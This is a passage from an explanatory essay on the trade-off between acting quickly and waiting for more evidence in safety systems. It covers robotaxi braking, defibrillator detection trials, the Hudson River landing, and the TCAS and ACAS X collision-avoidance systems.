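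Uber's engineers could have programmed the car to brake gently, as a middle course between braking hard and doing nothing. By 3.8 seconds before the impact, the software had begun to switch its label for the object back and forth. If the car had responded by braking at 2 m/s², it would have reached the woman about a second later, at about 23 mph. These are estimates on the same basis as the earlier ones. In that second she could have walked another metre or more, and the software would have had more time to work out where she was going. If the object had turned out to be a cyclist keeping to the next lane, the false alarm would have delayed the car by a few seconds and probably not endangered the car behind.

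The equivalent for Waymo would be a deadline on the request. If no answer came within, say, 20 seconds, the car would treat the signal as a four-way stop and proceed when the way was clear, or pull over if it was not. This would let some cars go that a person might have held back. The number is unknown because Waymo has not said how many of its 7,000 crossings followed a confirmation, or how often the staff answered "no".

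Simply making robotaxis hesitate less would be a mistake, because they can also fail to stop when they should. On 17 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that cars had driven through construction zones, and KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed encounters on Highway 101. A car that stops at a dark signal to wait for advice is a nuisance and sometimes worse, but one that drives into a closed lane at freeway speed has the same need to reassess and far less time to do it.

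## Implanted defibrillators and the trials of a longer wait

Regulators are still collecting evidence on how often cars brake unnecessarily and how much harm that does. Cardiologists have much better evidence on a similar choice, because they have randomly assigned patients' implanted defibrillators to wait for different lengths of time before treating a fast heartbeat and counted the false alarms and deaths.

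### How the device decides

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered device that sits under the skin of the chest, with a wire running to the heart. It monitors the heart for two dangerous rhythms in the ventricles, the main pumping chambers. In ventricular tachycardia the ventricles beat very fast, and the patient may collapse or hardly notice. In ventricular fibrillation they quiver without pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless something restores a normal rhythm.

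The device can deliver two treatments. Antitachycardia pacing is a short burst of weak pulses that can interrupt a tachycardia without pain. A shock is much stronger and hurts, and the device takes several seconds to charge for it.

An ICD judges a rhythm mainly by its rate and how long it lasts. The wire picks up an electrical signal at each beat, and the device measures the interval between signals, so an interval of 300 milliseconds means 200 beats a minute. The doctor sets one or more bands of heart rate, called zones, and how long a rhythm must stay in each before the device treats it. Some manufacturers measure that time in seconds, while others count beats, for example requiring 18 of the last 24 to be fast, which allows for a few slow or missed ones. Many devices also check features such as how suddenly the rhythm began and how regular it is. These checks, called discriminators, help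 separate ventricular rhythms from fast rhythms that start higher in the heart.

*Inappropriate therapy* is pacing or a shock given for anything other than ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation. The usual cause is a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers. Other causes include the device counting one beat twice or picking up electrical noise from a broken wire.

### Why early devices acted within seconds

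Michel Mirowski conceived the implanted defibrillator after his mentor died of a sudden arrhythmia, according to *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024). Levi Watkins implanted the first one in February 1980, in a 57-year-old woman at the Johns Hopkins Hospital. The early models weighed 280 grams and detected only fibrillation, and doctors could not adjust their settings.

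Later models could also treat slower tachycardias, and doctors set them to act quickly and at fairly low heart rates. Martini, Kalscheur and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* that doctors believed an untreated ventricular rhythm would get worse and might kill. The settings caused more inappropriate shocks, but doctors thought rapid treatment was necessary. The threshold for treatment is very low when the alternative to a painful, unnecessary shock is the risk of missing a fatal rhythm.

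A device that waits ten seconds still treats the rhythm if it continues. The harm to weigh against a false alarm is therefore the extra harm from a ten-second delay, not the harm from never treating the patient. That extra harm may be slight if the patient's blood is still circulating, and severe if it is not.

### Dangerous rhythms that end by themselves

In the earlier sensor example, a danger was either real or not, and more readings only helped to tell which. In the heart, a real danger can also pass without treatment. The PainFREE Rx II trial, which began in 2001, randomly assigned patients to pacing or a shock as the first treatment for a fast ventricular tachycardia. *State of the art of ICD programming* (Mastenbroek, Pedersen and colleagues, 2014) reports that 34% of the episodes in the shock group ended while the device was still charging, which took a median of 3.3 seconds. When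 the device paced first, pacing ended 73% of the episodes.

Other evidence suggested that ICDs were overtreating patients. In two major trials comparing ICDs with ordinary care, the devices treated ventricular rhythms two to three times as often as sudden cardiac arrest occurred in patients without one, so many of the treated rhythms probably would not have been fatal.

The PREPARE study, which started in 2003, tested defibrillator settings that delayed treatment in 700 patients who had never had a dangerous ventricular rhythm but were at high risk of one. The devices treated only rhythms of at least 182 beats a minute that lasted for 30 of 40 beats. In the first year, 9% of the patients received a shock, compared with 17% of 689 patients from earlier trials whose doctors had chosen the settings. Fainting caused by arrhythmia did not increase. PREPARE was not randomised, so other differences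 between the two groups could account for some of the gap.

Some evidence comes from patients who delayed their own shocks. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reviews wearable defibrillators, which let a conscious patient hold off a shock by pressing a button. In a European registry of 781 people, 22 did so a total of 47 times. In 24 of those episodes, the patient was in sustained ventricular tachycardia but still well enough to press the button. The registry can't show what would have happened in these episodes without treatment.

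### MADIT-RIT

The Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy (MADIT-RIT), reported in 2012, compared different waits in devices made by Boston Scientific, which funded the trial. Arthur Moss led it. The investigators randomly assigned 1,500 patients with no history of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. The percentages in the table come from the American College of Cardiology's summary of the trial.

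| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Had inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had inappropriate shocks | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Had therapy for a ventricular rhythm | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainted | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
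| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The trial's main measure was the time to a patient's first inappropriate therapy. With high-rate settings, first inappropriate therapies occurred at about a fifth of the rate seen with conventional settings (hazard ratio 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.34). With delayed settings, they occurred at about a quarter of the conventional rate (hazard ratio 0.24, 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.40). Both reductions are large, and chance is unlikely to explain them.

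Treatment of real ventricular rhythms also fell sharply, yet patients in the three groups fainted equally often. In the delayed group, the device waited a full minute before treating a heart rate of 180. If many patients had needed treatment during that minute, fainting would probably have been more common in that group.

For death from any cause, the hazard ratio was 0.45 in the high-rate group (0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 in the delayed group (0.30 to 1.02). The interval for the delayed group just includes 1, which would mean no difference. The percentages correspond to 34 deaths with conventional settings, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group, so the clearest result, for the high-rate group, rests on a difference of 18 deaths. In its summary, the College calls the findings "hypothesis generating".

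Moss was more confident. In *A New Era in ICD Therapy* (2012), an interview on a New England Journal of Medicine blog, he recommended high-rate settings because they were simpler to program and the patients who had them fared best overall. But those patients' devices did not treat rhythms below 200 beats a minute, and at or above that rate they waited 1.5 seconds longer than conventional devices, which was not the longest wait in the trial. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence for ignoring moderately fast rhythms than for waiting 12 seconds to treat very fast ones.

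### ADVANCE III and the combined results

ADVANCE III tested the wait more directly. It randomly assigned 1,902 patients at 94 centres to devices that treated a fast rhythm once either 18 of 24 beats or 30 of 40 reached about 188 beats a minute (Gasparini, Proclemer and colleagues, 2013, *Effect of long-detection interval vs standard-detection interval for implantable cardioverter-defibrillators*). The extra twelve beats take 3.8 seconds at that rate and 2.4 seconds at 300 beats a minute.

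With the longer count, the devices delivered 42 treatments per 100 patient-years, against 67 with the shorter one. First inappropriate shocks fell from 11.6 to 5.1 per 100 patient-years. Death rates were similar, at 5.5 with the longer count and 6.3 with the shorter, a difference that chance could easily produce. Fainting from arrhythmia was more common with the longer count, at 3.1 against 1.9. That difference could also be chance, but the confidence interval runs from a 24% lower rate to one more than three times as high, so the trial was too small to rule out some extra fainting. Hospital admissions fell from 51.7 to 42.1 per 100 patient-years, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Avoid Delivering Therapies for Nonsustained Arrhythmias in ICD Patients*.

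*Different impact of long-detection interval and anti-tachycardia pacing in reducing unnecessary shocks* (Arenal, Proclemer and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of the trial, covers only true ventricular rhythms that the devices had paced. The devices paced 208 such episodes with the shorter count and 138 with the longer one, a 39% drop in the rate. This fits well with PainFREE Rx II, where about a third of episodes ended in roughly the same number of seconds.

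Fewer patients needed treatment after the longer wait, but pacing was less effective against the rhythms that persisted. It ended 52% of them, compared with 63% after the shorter wait. The longer wait still left fewer episodes for a shock to treat, 66 compared with 78. Pacing or the first shock ended more than nine in ten episodes in both groups.

The College's *ADVANCEIII Trial Shows Better Outcomes With Long Detection Programming* (2017) also reported a fall in deaths among 545 patients with single-chamber devices. When a trial shows no clear difference in deaths overall, a difference in one subgroup is weak evidence, because with enough subgroups one is likely to show a difference by chance.

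*Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* (2014) combined MADIT-RIT, ADVANCE III, PREPARE and three other studies, with a total of 7,687 patients. Settings that reduced treatment were associated with 30% fewer deaths (95% confidence interval 16% to 41%), and with 26% fewer in the four randomised trials alone (11% to 40%). Fainting rates did not differ significantly. The studies changed rate limits and other settings as well as the wait before treatment, so the analysis can't separate their effects.

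### Why fewer patients may have died

One explanation for the fall in deaths is that the treatments themselves injure the heart. *The Defibrillation Conundrum*, a review of how shocks may damage heart muscle, recommends limiting unnecessary ones. But in MADIT-RIT, similar numbers of patients in all three groups received shocks, whether appropriate or inappropriate. The large drop was in pacing, so shocks alone are unlikely to explain the fall in deaths.

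Pacing could be harmful if it speeds up a rhythm or starts a dangerous one. A later analysis of the MADIT-RIT patients found no increased risk of death among those who had received only pacing for a true ventricular rhythm. The hazard ratio was 1.02, but its confidence interval of 0.36 to 2.88 is also compatible with substantial harm or benefit. Patients who had received inappropriate therapy of any kind died at 2.6 times the rate of those who had not. The ratio was 6.3 for shocks given to true ventricular rhythms. Neither ratio shows that the treatment caused deaths, because a failing heart produces more arrhythmias and is also more likely to stop.

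The difference between the two trials is still unexplained. The College suggests that the length of the delay may matter, since some waits in MADIT-RIT were much longer than any in ADVANCE III. But that would not explain the high-rate group, which had the largest reduction in deaths despite a wait of only 2.5 seconds. The difference could also be due to chance, because MADIT-RIT had few deaths, and a true reduction of about a quarter would be consistent with both trials.

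Later reviews mostly accept the practical advice but don't settle the mechanism. In October 2026, De Sensi and colleagues treated restrained settings as the standard and concluded that many fast ventricular rhythms don't need instant treatment. They warned against counting each treated rhythm as a life saved.

Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, had drawn a broader principle from MADIT-RIT in an editorial. Stuart's *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming* quotes him advising doctors to favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", though he accepted that this would leave some important arrhythmias undetected. The devices all acted once a rhythm had lasted for a set time, which is not strictly waiting for certainty, and many of the rhythms they treated may still have been harmless.

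Clinics were slow to adopt the new settings. Martini and colleagues cite a registry in which 64% of patients with older devices had some reprogramming within 20 months of MADIT-RIT, but only 2% received the trial's settings. They suggest that doctors may leave a device alone until it misfires. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* reports that inappropriate shocks fell rapidly among children after a move to higher rates and longer waits, mostly in 2013 and 2014.

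### Fibrillation left untreated

*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten patients whose defibrillators were working normally but failed to treat fibrillation in time. Five died of it, four needed a shock from outside the body, and one received a late shock from the device.

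In nine of the ten, the fibrillation did not meet the criteria the doctor had set. Signals during fibrillation are often small and uneven, and a device that has just picked up a large one may miss the small ones that follow. Each missed signal makes the interval look longer and the heart look slower.

One device detected fibrillation in a 66-year-old man and spent about eight seconds charging. It then missed several small signals, classified the rhythm as normal after five slow intervals, and cancelled the shock. Paramedics restored his heartbeat 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage. Cancelling a shock is useful when an abnormal rhythm ends during charging, as many did in PainFREE Rx II, but here the device had misread the rhythm. It would have delivered the shock if his doctor had set it to treat rhythms from 180 beats a minute, the limit tested in the manufacturer's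 trial, instead of 190.

Another device counted beats in its tachycardia zone only if they were consecutive. During fibrillation in an 87-year-old man, it missed signals, which kept resetting the count to zero, much as Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

A 75-year-old man developed a tachycardia whose rate jumped by 19% at the start. His defibrillator was set to require a 20% jump, so it classed the rhythm as coming from the upper chambers. Within 13 minutes he was in fibrillation. The device missed some signals, measured 217 beats a minute and treated the irregularity of the rhythm as a sign that it was harmless. While the measured rate stayed in the zone where the device used this test, a longer wait would only have added irregular beats, and so more evidence for the wrong conclusion.

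At the two hospitals that tracked all deaths among their ICD patients, untreated fibrillation caused 5 of the 47. But most of the ten patients had rate limits that the general guidelines allowed and no trial had tested on their make of device. No patient with settings from a trial of the same make of device failed to get a timely first shock. According to the paper, trials of restrained settings had recorded no deaths from untreated ventricular arrhythmias among 6,414 patients. If the trials recorded every such death, the true risk over their follow-up was very probably below about one in 2,000.

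The trials may have missed some cases in which a device responded badly to an arrhythmia. *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review led from Barts Heart Centre in London, reports that doctors rarely read an ICD's memory after a patient dies. In one trial, six of the 24 devices read after sudden deaths had responded badly to a ventricular arrhythmia. Reports of untreated arrhythmias to the US Food and Drug Administration rose faster than the number of implants between 2019 and 2023. The review suggests that higher rate limits and longer waits may be part of the reason, but it has no comparison that could show this. Doctors are more likely to read a device when they already suspect a fault, and an arrhythmia in its memory may be a late effect of dying from something else.

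Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020) acknowledge these reports in their update to the international guidelines, *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*. They point out that a patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never knows it, while doctors record a failure to treat in detail. They therefore give more weight to randomised trials than to individual cases. This is reasonable because a count of deaths from any cause includes both patients who died of untreated fibrillation and any killed by unnecessary treatment. However, relying on the trials protects only patients whose devices use settings close to those tested.

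### Shorter waits for more dangerous rhythms

In the delayed-therapy group of MADIT-RIT, defibrillators waited 60 seconds before treating a heart rate of 170 to 199 beats a minute, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds at 250 or more. A rate of 180 may come from exercise or a rhythm that starts in the upper chambers, and even a true ventricular tachycardia at that rate may leave the patient awake. At 250, a harmless explanation is much less likely, and the heart may be pumping very little blood. Each extra second therefore does more harm and is less likely to change the decision, which in sequential testing is a reason to stop collecting evidence sooner.

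Counting beats has a similar effect without extra settings, because a faster rhythm reaches the count sooner. A count of 30 takes 9.6 seconds at 188 beats a minute, 7.2 seconds at 250 and 6 seconds at 300. The wait shortens much less than in MADIT-RIT's delayed group, so a doctor who wants a long wait for slower rhythms and a short one for faster rhythms still needs separate zones.

Defibrillators can even be set never to treat the slowest rhythms. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 1.9% had symptoms with an untreated ventricular rhythm between 170 and 220, and the investigators attributed no deaths to the settings. The registry had no comparison group, and its patients had never had a dangerous rhythm before they got the device.

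The opposite extreme is a patient who has already collapsed in cardiac arrest. Rescuers press on the chest to keep some blood moving, but they usually stop while an external defibrillator analyses the rhythm and while everyone stands clear for the shock. Cheskes and colleagues (2011), in *Perishock Pause*, studied 815 people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital. The odds of leaving hospital alive were about half as high when the pause before the shock lasted 20 seconds or more as when it lasted less than 10. Crews that paused longer may have faced harder cases, which could explain some of the difference. But a long check is hard to justify when the patient very likely needs help and the pause interrupts their only blood flow.

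Varying the wait by heart rate works only if the device measures the rate correctly, and several of the untreated patients died because theirs did not. Fibrillation most needs a short wait, but missed signals can make it look slow enough for a zone with a long wait, or for no treatment at all. The device that measured 217 beats a minute in the 75-year-old man would have skipped the regularity check if it had measured more than 231. Doctors can allow for such errors by starting the fast zone at a lower rate. Barts starts its fibrillation zone at 230 beats a minute, while the guidelines suggest 250. The manufacturer Abbott has also added an algorithm to catch fibrillation that the ordinary count misses.

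## Aircraft emergencies and decisions made in advance

A doctor sets a defibrillator's rate limits and waiting times long before the patient's heart goes wrong, so the device has little to work out in the emergency. Airlines similarly rely on *decisions made in advance*, which are responses worked out before an emergency and carried out as soon as their trigger appears. Pilots have checklists of such responses, and large airliners carry a device that commands a climb or descent when another aircraft comes too close. But some emergencies don't match any checklist, and then the crew have to think while the aircraft loses height.

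### Flight 1549 and the choice of the river

On 15 January 2009 US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed on the Hudson River three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries. The times below come from the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) and the cockpit and radio recordings.

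| Seconds after the bird strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 | Sullenberger takes over the controls |
| 17 | He calls for the checklist for failure of both engines |
| 19 | The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 3,060 feet |
| 22 | He radios that he is turning back towards LaGuardia |
| 59 | He turns down a LaGuardia runway and mentions the Hudson |
| 112 | He agrees to try Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey |
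| 134 | He rules out Teterboro |
| 212 | The aircraft touches down on the river |

Investigators wanted to know whether he could have reached a runway. That April, pilots in Toulouse flew an A320 simulator set to the flight's wind, temperature and weight, starting just before the engines failed. After excluding five runs for bad data or equipment faults, the investigators had 15 in which the pilot turned for an airport immediately. Eight succeeded: five of seven to LaGuardia's runway 13, two of six to its runway 22, and one of two to Teterboro. In another run, to runway 13, the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew needs to recognise the problem and decide what to do, and the attempt failed.

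These are small numbers. Eight successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 27% to 79%, and a single failure after a delay proves little.

The board nevertheless concluded that landing on the river gave the best chance of a survivable accident. The investigators had fully briefed the simulator pilots, who knew the engines would fail and could turn without diagnosing anything, but Sullenberger had to find out how much thrust was left. He told the board that turning towards LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he fell short. A direct return would also have taken a gliding airliner over Manhattan.

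The action threshold helps to explain why Sullenberger wanted to be so sure of reaching the runway. Suppose that falling short of it and failing to land on the water would each kill everyone on board. Turning back is then the better choice only if the chance of reaching the runway is higher than the chance of surviving a water landing. Sullenberger said he was confident of a successful water landing. If he had put the chance at 80%, he would have needed a better than 80% chance of reaching the runway, and forewarned pilots in a simulator succeeded 53% of the time. Counting the people on the ground raises the required chance further.

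Landing on the river was also risky. The investigators simulated water landings, aiming for the shallow descent angle that the aircraft's designers had assumed, but the aircraft came down more steeply in 11 of the 12 usable runs. An Airbus test pilot achieved the angle once, by skimming a few feet above the surface until the aircraft slowed. Flight 1549 hit the water at a steep angle, which damaged the rear of the fuselage. Even so, Airbus called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" but judged the river the most appropriate decision, according to CBS News' *NTSB*.

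The river was also a good fallback because it was available for the whole descent, while LaGuardia was beyond reach after roughly half a minute. Time spent thinking ruled out LaGuardia but did little harm to the option of landing on the river.

### A glide path in under a second

In 2010 the aerospace engineer Ella Atkins, in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, tested whether a computer could have found a runway in time. She took a planning program from 2004 and 2005, changed only its figures for how an A320 glides, and gave it the position, height and heading from the flight's data recorder.

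The program first estimates how far the aircraft can glide in each direction, lists the runways in that area that are long and wide enough, and ranks them by features such as length, wind and distance from the edge of the area. It then calculates the shortest path to the top-ranked runway, given how tightly the aircraft can turn. If the aircraft can't glide that far, the program tries the next runway. If the aircraft would arrive too high, the program lengthens the path so that the aircraft loses the extra height. This takes less than a second on an ordinary computer.

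Atkins ran it from successive points on the recorded track, four seconds apart.

| Seconds after the highest point | Best runway the planner could reach at LaGuardia |
|---|---|
| 4 | Runway 31, into the wind |
| 8 | Runway 13, with a tailwind |
| 12 | Runway 22, with a crosswind and little to spare |
| 16 | None |

Atkins describes the window as about 16 seconds after the bird strike, but the calculations count from the aircraft's highest point, which it reached about 19 seconds after the strike according to the NTSB's times. The last successful plan would then start about 31 seconds after the strike and the first failure about 35. A 35-second delay also failed in the Toulouse simulator, and this agreement makes that single run more convincing.

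The options also got worse before they disappeared. A four-second delay meant landing with a tailwind instead of a headwind, and another four seconds left a runway with almost no margin.

Sullenberger had the controls within 12 seconds of the strike, and the checklist was in use soon after. But he didn't rule out LaGuardia until 59 seconds after the strike, nearly half a minute after the planner could last find a way back. If a computer had detected the loss of thrust and displayed a path within five seconds, and he had taken ten more to check and accept it, he could have started the turn with about 15 seconds to spare. The reasoning was sound but took too long, and a faster way of doing it would have kept the runways within reach.

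Several things limit that conclusion. The planner had no model of buildings or terrain, and it assumed a steady wind and a perfectly flown path. Atkins was more cautious elsewhere, assuming no thrust and ignoring the height the aircraft could have gained by slowing down. Seven of the 15 simulator pilots who turned at once still failed to land safely, so a computed path might not work in flight. A sensible pilot might also have seen a narrow computed margin and still chosen the river. Even then, the planner would have spared him the exchanges with the controller about runways he could not reach.

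### A checklist for the wrong altitude

The crew did have a decision made in advance, the checklist for losing both engines. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where airliners spend most of their time, and had not considered writing one for low altitude. It was three pages long. One part required 300 knots to restart the engines, a speed the aircraft was too low and too slow to reach. The checklist also required 30-second waits at more than one point, in an emergency that lasted less than four minutes.

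The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, and the crew got through about a third of the checklist. They never reached the part on landing in water, which was the most relevant to them. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

Within about ten seconds of the bird strike, Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. The checklist put that step after the waits, and the crew would not have reached it by following the list in order. The power unit kept the aircraft's normal flight controls working, including the protection against stalling.

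Preparation did help. The first officer had just finished his training on the aircraft and found the right checklist at once. But the checklist was written for a crew with far more time, which limited how much it could help. Sullenberger could not have had much practice at landing an airliner on water, so his judgment did not fully meet the Kahneman-Klein conditions. He relied on what he could see and on skills he had practised, such as judging a glide.

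### How TCAS turns distance into time

When two aircraft are about to collide, their pilots have less than a minute to think. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, engineers spent decades developing a device to warn pilots when air traffic control had failed to keep aircraft apart. Early versions worked in staged tests, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and the airlines judged that they would raise so many false alarms near busy airports that pilots would stop trusting them. Congress made such a device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), compulsory after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986. Large airliners carry the version called TCAS II.

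A 2011 booklet from the FAA explains how it works. The device sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply, and it works out each one's distance from the replies. Successive replies show how fast the distance is shrinking. The time to closest approach, which engineers call tau, is then:

tau in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles / closing speed in knots.

Two aircraft five miles apart and closing at 720 knots have a tau, or time to closest approach, of 25 seconds. The collision avoidance system also calculates the time until they reach the same altitude, and it normally raises an alert only when both times fall below limits that depend on altitude.

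| Altitude | Seconds to closest approach: warning | Seconds to closest approach: command |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above ground | 20 | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 feet above ground | 25 | 15 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 feet | 30 | 20 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 feet | 40 | 25 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 feet | 45 | 30 |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 | 35 |

Time is a better measure of urgency than distance because a fast aircraft five miles away may be more urgent than a slow one two miles away. But time alone fails when one aircraft approaches another slowly. At a closing speed of 60 knots, an aircraft half a mile away is still 30 seconds away, and a small change of course could close the gap. The designers therefore added minimum distances. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the device treats any aircraft within 0.55 miles as close enough for a command, whatever the closing speed.

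The warning, a voice saying "Traffic, traffic", prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. The command tells them what to do, for example "Climb, climb". To choose the command, the device projects the other aircraft's path to the closest approach, calculates how much vertical separation a climb or a descent by its own aircraft would give, and generally picks whichever gives more. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the devices exchange messages so that one commands a climb and the other a descent.

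The designers assumed that a pilot would begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and build up to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the command comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, that leaves 20 seconds to move the aircraft, enough for about 460 feet after allowing for the time it takes to reach full vertical speed. If the pilot took 15 seconds to respond, the aircraft would move only about 210 feet. At altitudes between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the device is designed to provide 350 feet of separation, so a pilot who spends ten extra seconds checking a command has probably lost the margin it was meant to provide.

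With TCAS, therefore, nearly all the weighing of options happens before the alert. The FAA's studies found that the device would cause some near collisions, but that the total would be less than a tenth of the number without it. A pilot who follows every command will occasionally follow a harmful one, but will still be much safer overall than a pilot who stops to judge each.

Pilots don't always obey the device, particularly when its commands seem unreasonable. The FAA found that they ignored most initial commands to reverse direction, such as an order to climb during a descent. Engineers revised the device so that its first command in many of those encounters is to level off. False alarms disrupt flights and also teach pilots to doubt the device.

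### Überlingen

The paired commands work only if both crews obey. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS commanded a climb, and the freighter's commanded a descent. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the freighter's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

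Either plan would have worked if both crews had followed it. The devices' commands would have sent the Tupolev up and the freighter down. The controller expected the freighter to hold its altitude while the Tupolev passed below it. The controller could not see the devices' commands on the radar screen, and neither crew knew that the other was following a different plan.

A similar conflict had nearly caused a much larger disaster the year before. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* recounts that the crew of a Japan Airlines 747 followed the controller's instruction instead of their TCAS command. The 747 and a DC-10 from the same airline, carrying 677 people between them, missed each other by a few metres after the 747's pilots took sudden evasive action.

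International rules at the time did not make clear enough which instruction a crew should follow. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, revised them to say that pilots should follow the TCAS command even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. This is safer even when the controller's plan is slightly better, because both crews need to follow the same plan. The devices on the two aircraft coordinate their commands, and each command is safe on the assumption that the other crew will obey theirs. If a crew pause to weigh their two instructions, or choose the wrong one, they disrupt a coordinated plan that they can't see.

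Engineers also changed the device. Version 7.1, which the FAA booklet describes, can reverse its commands in more cases where two aircraft are both climbing or both descending towards a collision. This helps protect a crew that follows its command when the other crew does not.

Another solution is for aircraft to carry out TCAS commands automatically. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European research programme, modelled this and found that automatic responses with a delay of four seconds or less brought significant further safety benefits, regardless of how many other aircraft obeyed their commands. But an automatic response removes the crew's chance to reject a command based on a faulty sensor, which is the subject of the next section.

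### Working out the answers on the ground

TCAS applies fixed rules written by people, while its intended successor, ACAS X, uses rules produced by calculation. In a review of collision-avoidance research, Katz (2025) counts both among the systems that regulators have validated and accepted.

ACAS X starts from a model of how encounters unfold, which includes the chance that the other aircraft will turn, climb or level off and that the pilot will respond late. The designers assign a large loss to a collision and a small one to each needless alert. A computer on the ground then uses *dynamic programming* to work backwards from the moment of closest approach. It calculates the best action for every possible situation one second before, uses those results to find the best action two seconds before, and so on. The aircraft carries the results in a large table, so in flight the device only has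 to estimate its situation and look up the best action.

A made-up example shows how the calculation works. The vertical gap between two aircraft is 0, 1, 2 or 3 units. In each time step it stays the same with probability one half, and otherwise is equally likely to shrink or grow by one unit, except that from 0 it can only grow. A gap of 0 at the closest approach is a collision, with a loss of 100. Each alert adds 5 to the loss and always prevents a collision if at least two steps remain, but is too late with one step left. The table gives the expected loss from not alerting yet, assuming the system makes the best choice at every later step.

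| Gap now | One step left | Two steps left | Three steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 37.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

With two steps left, the system should alert wherever the expected loss from waiting is above 5, which is at a gap of 0, 1 or 2. The computer then uses this result to fill in the column for three steps left. From a gap of 2, the next step leads to a gap of 1 a quarter of the time and a gap of 2 half the time, and both require an alert, with a loss of 5. In the remaining quarter of cases, the gap grows to 3 and no alert is needed. The expected loss from waiting is therefore three-quarters of 5, or 3.75, so waiting is better than alerting at once, which has a loss of 5.

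With no alert, the chance of a collision from a gap of 2 is 9.4% with three steps left and 6.25% with two. A system that alerts whenever this chance exceeds 5% would alert in both cases. A system using the calculated table waits in the first case, although the danger is greater, because it can still alert at the next step and an alert may be unnecessary by then. With two steps left, it alerts because it will have no later chance. Unlike a fixed threshold, the calculation accounts for the deadline and the value of observing again before deciding.

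The sensors never give an exact position, so the system must also allow for measurement error. It can do so by averaging the entries for the situations it might be in, weighted by how likely each one is. If the gap is equally likely to be 2 or 3 with two steps left, the expected loss from waiting is the average of 6.25 and 0, or about 3.1, and the system should not alert yet.

The table is only as good as its model. Suppose the designers assume that an alert with two steps left always works, but real pilots need three. The system will wait at a gap of 2 with three steps left, as the table specifies, and its expected loss will be 13.1 instead of the 3.75 calculated from the model. It would do so without hesitating, and looking up the action would not reveal the error. Designers can test a table against millions of simulated encounters, which no pilot could do in 25 seconds, but they have to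 find such errors before the aircraft flies.

FAA studies suggest that the approach works. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports that they found ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, to be 20% safer than TCAS, with 65% fewer alerts. Lowering the threshold for action normally reduces misses but increases false alarms. ACAS Xa improved on both by better predicting which encounters would resolve themselves. These results come from simulations based on recorded encounters, because no airline was yet flying with the system when the report came out in January. In simulations of one version, TCAS did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance device, but this loss was much smaller than the overall gain.

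### Commands blocked near the ground

Neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa commands a manoeuvre close to the ground. As an aircraft descends, TCAS stops telling pilots to descend at around 1,100 feet and stops issuing any commands below about 900 feet. The designers set these limits to prevent false alarms, because aircraft waiting on the ground to take off were triggering commands in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which removes much of that problem, but nobody adjusted the limits, and ACAS Xa has the same ones.

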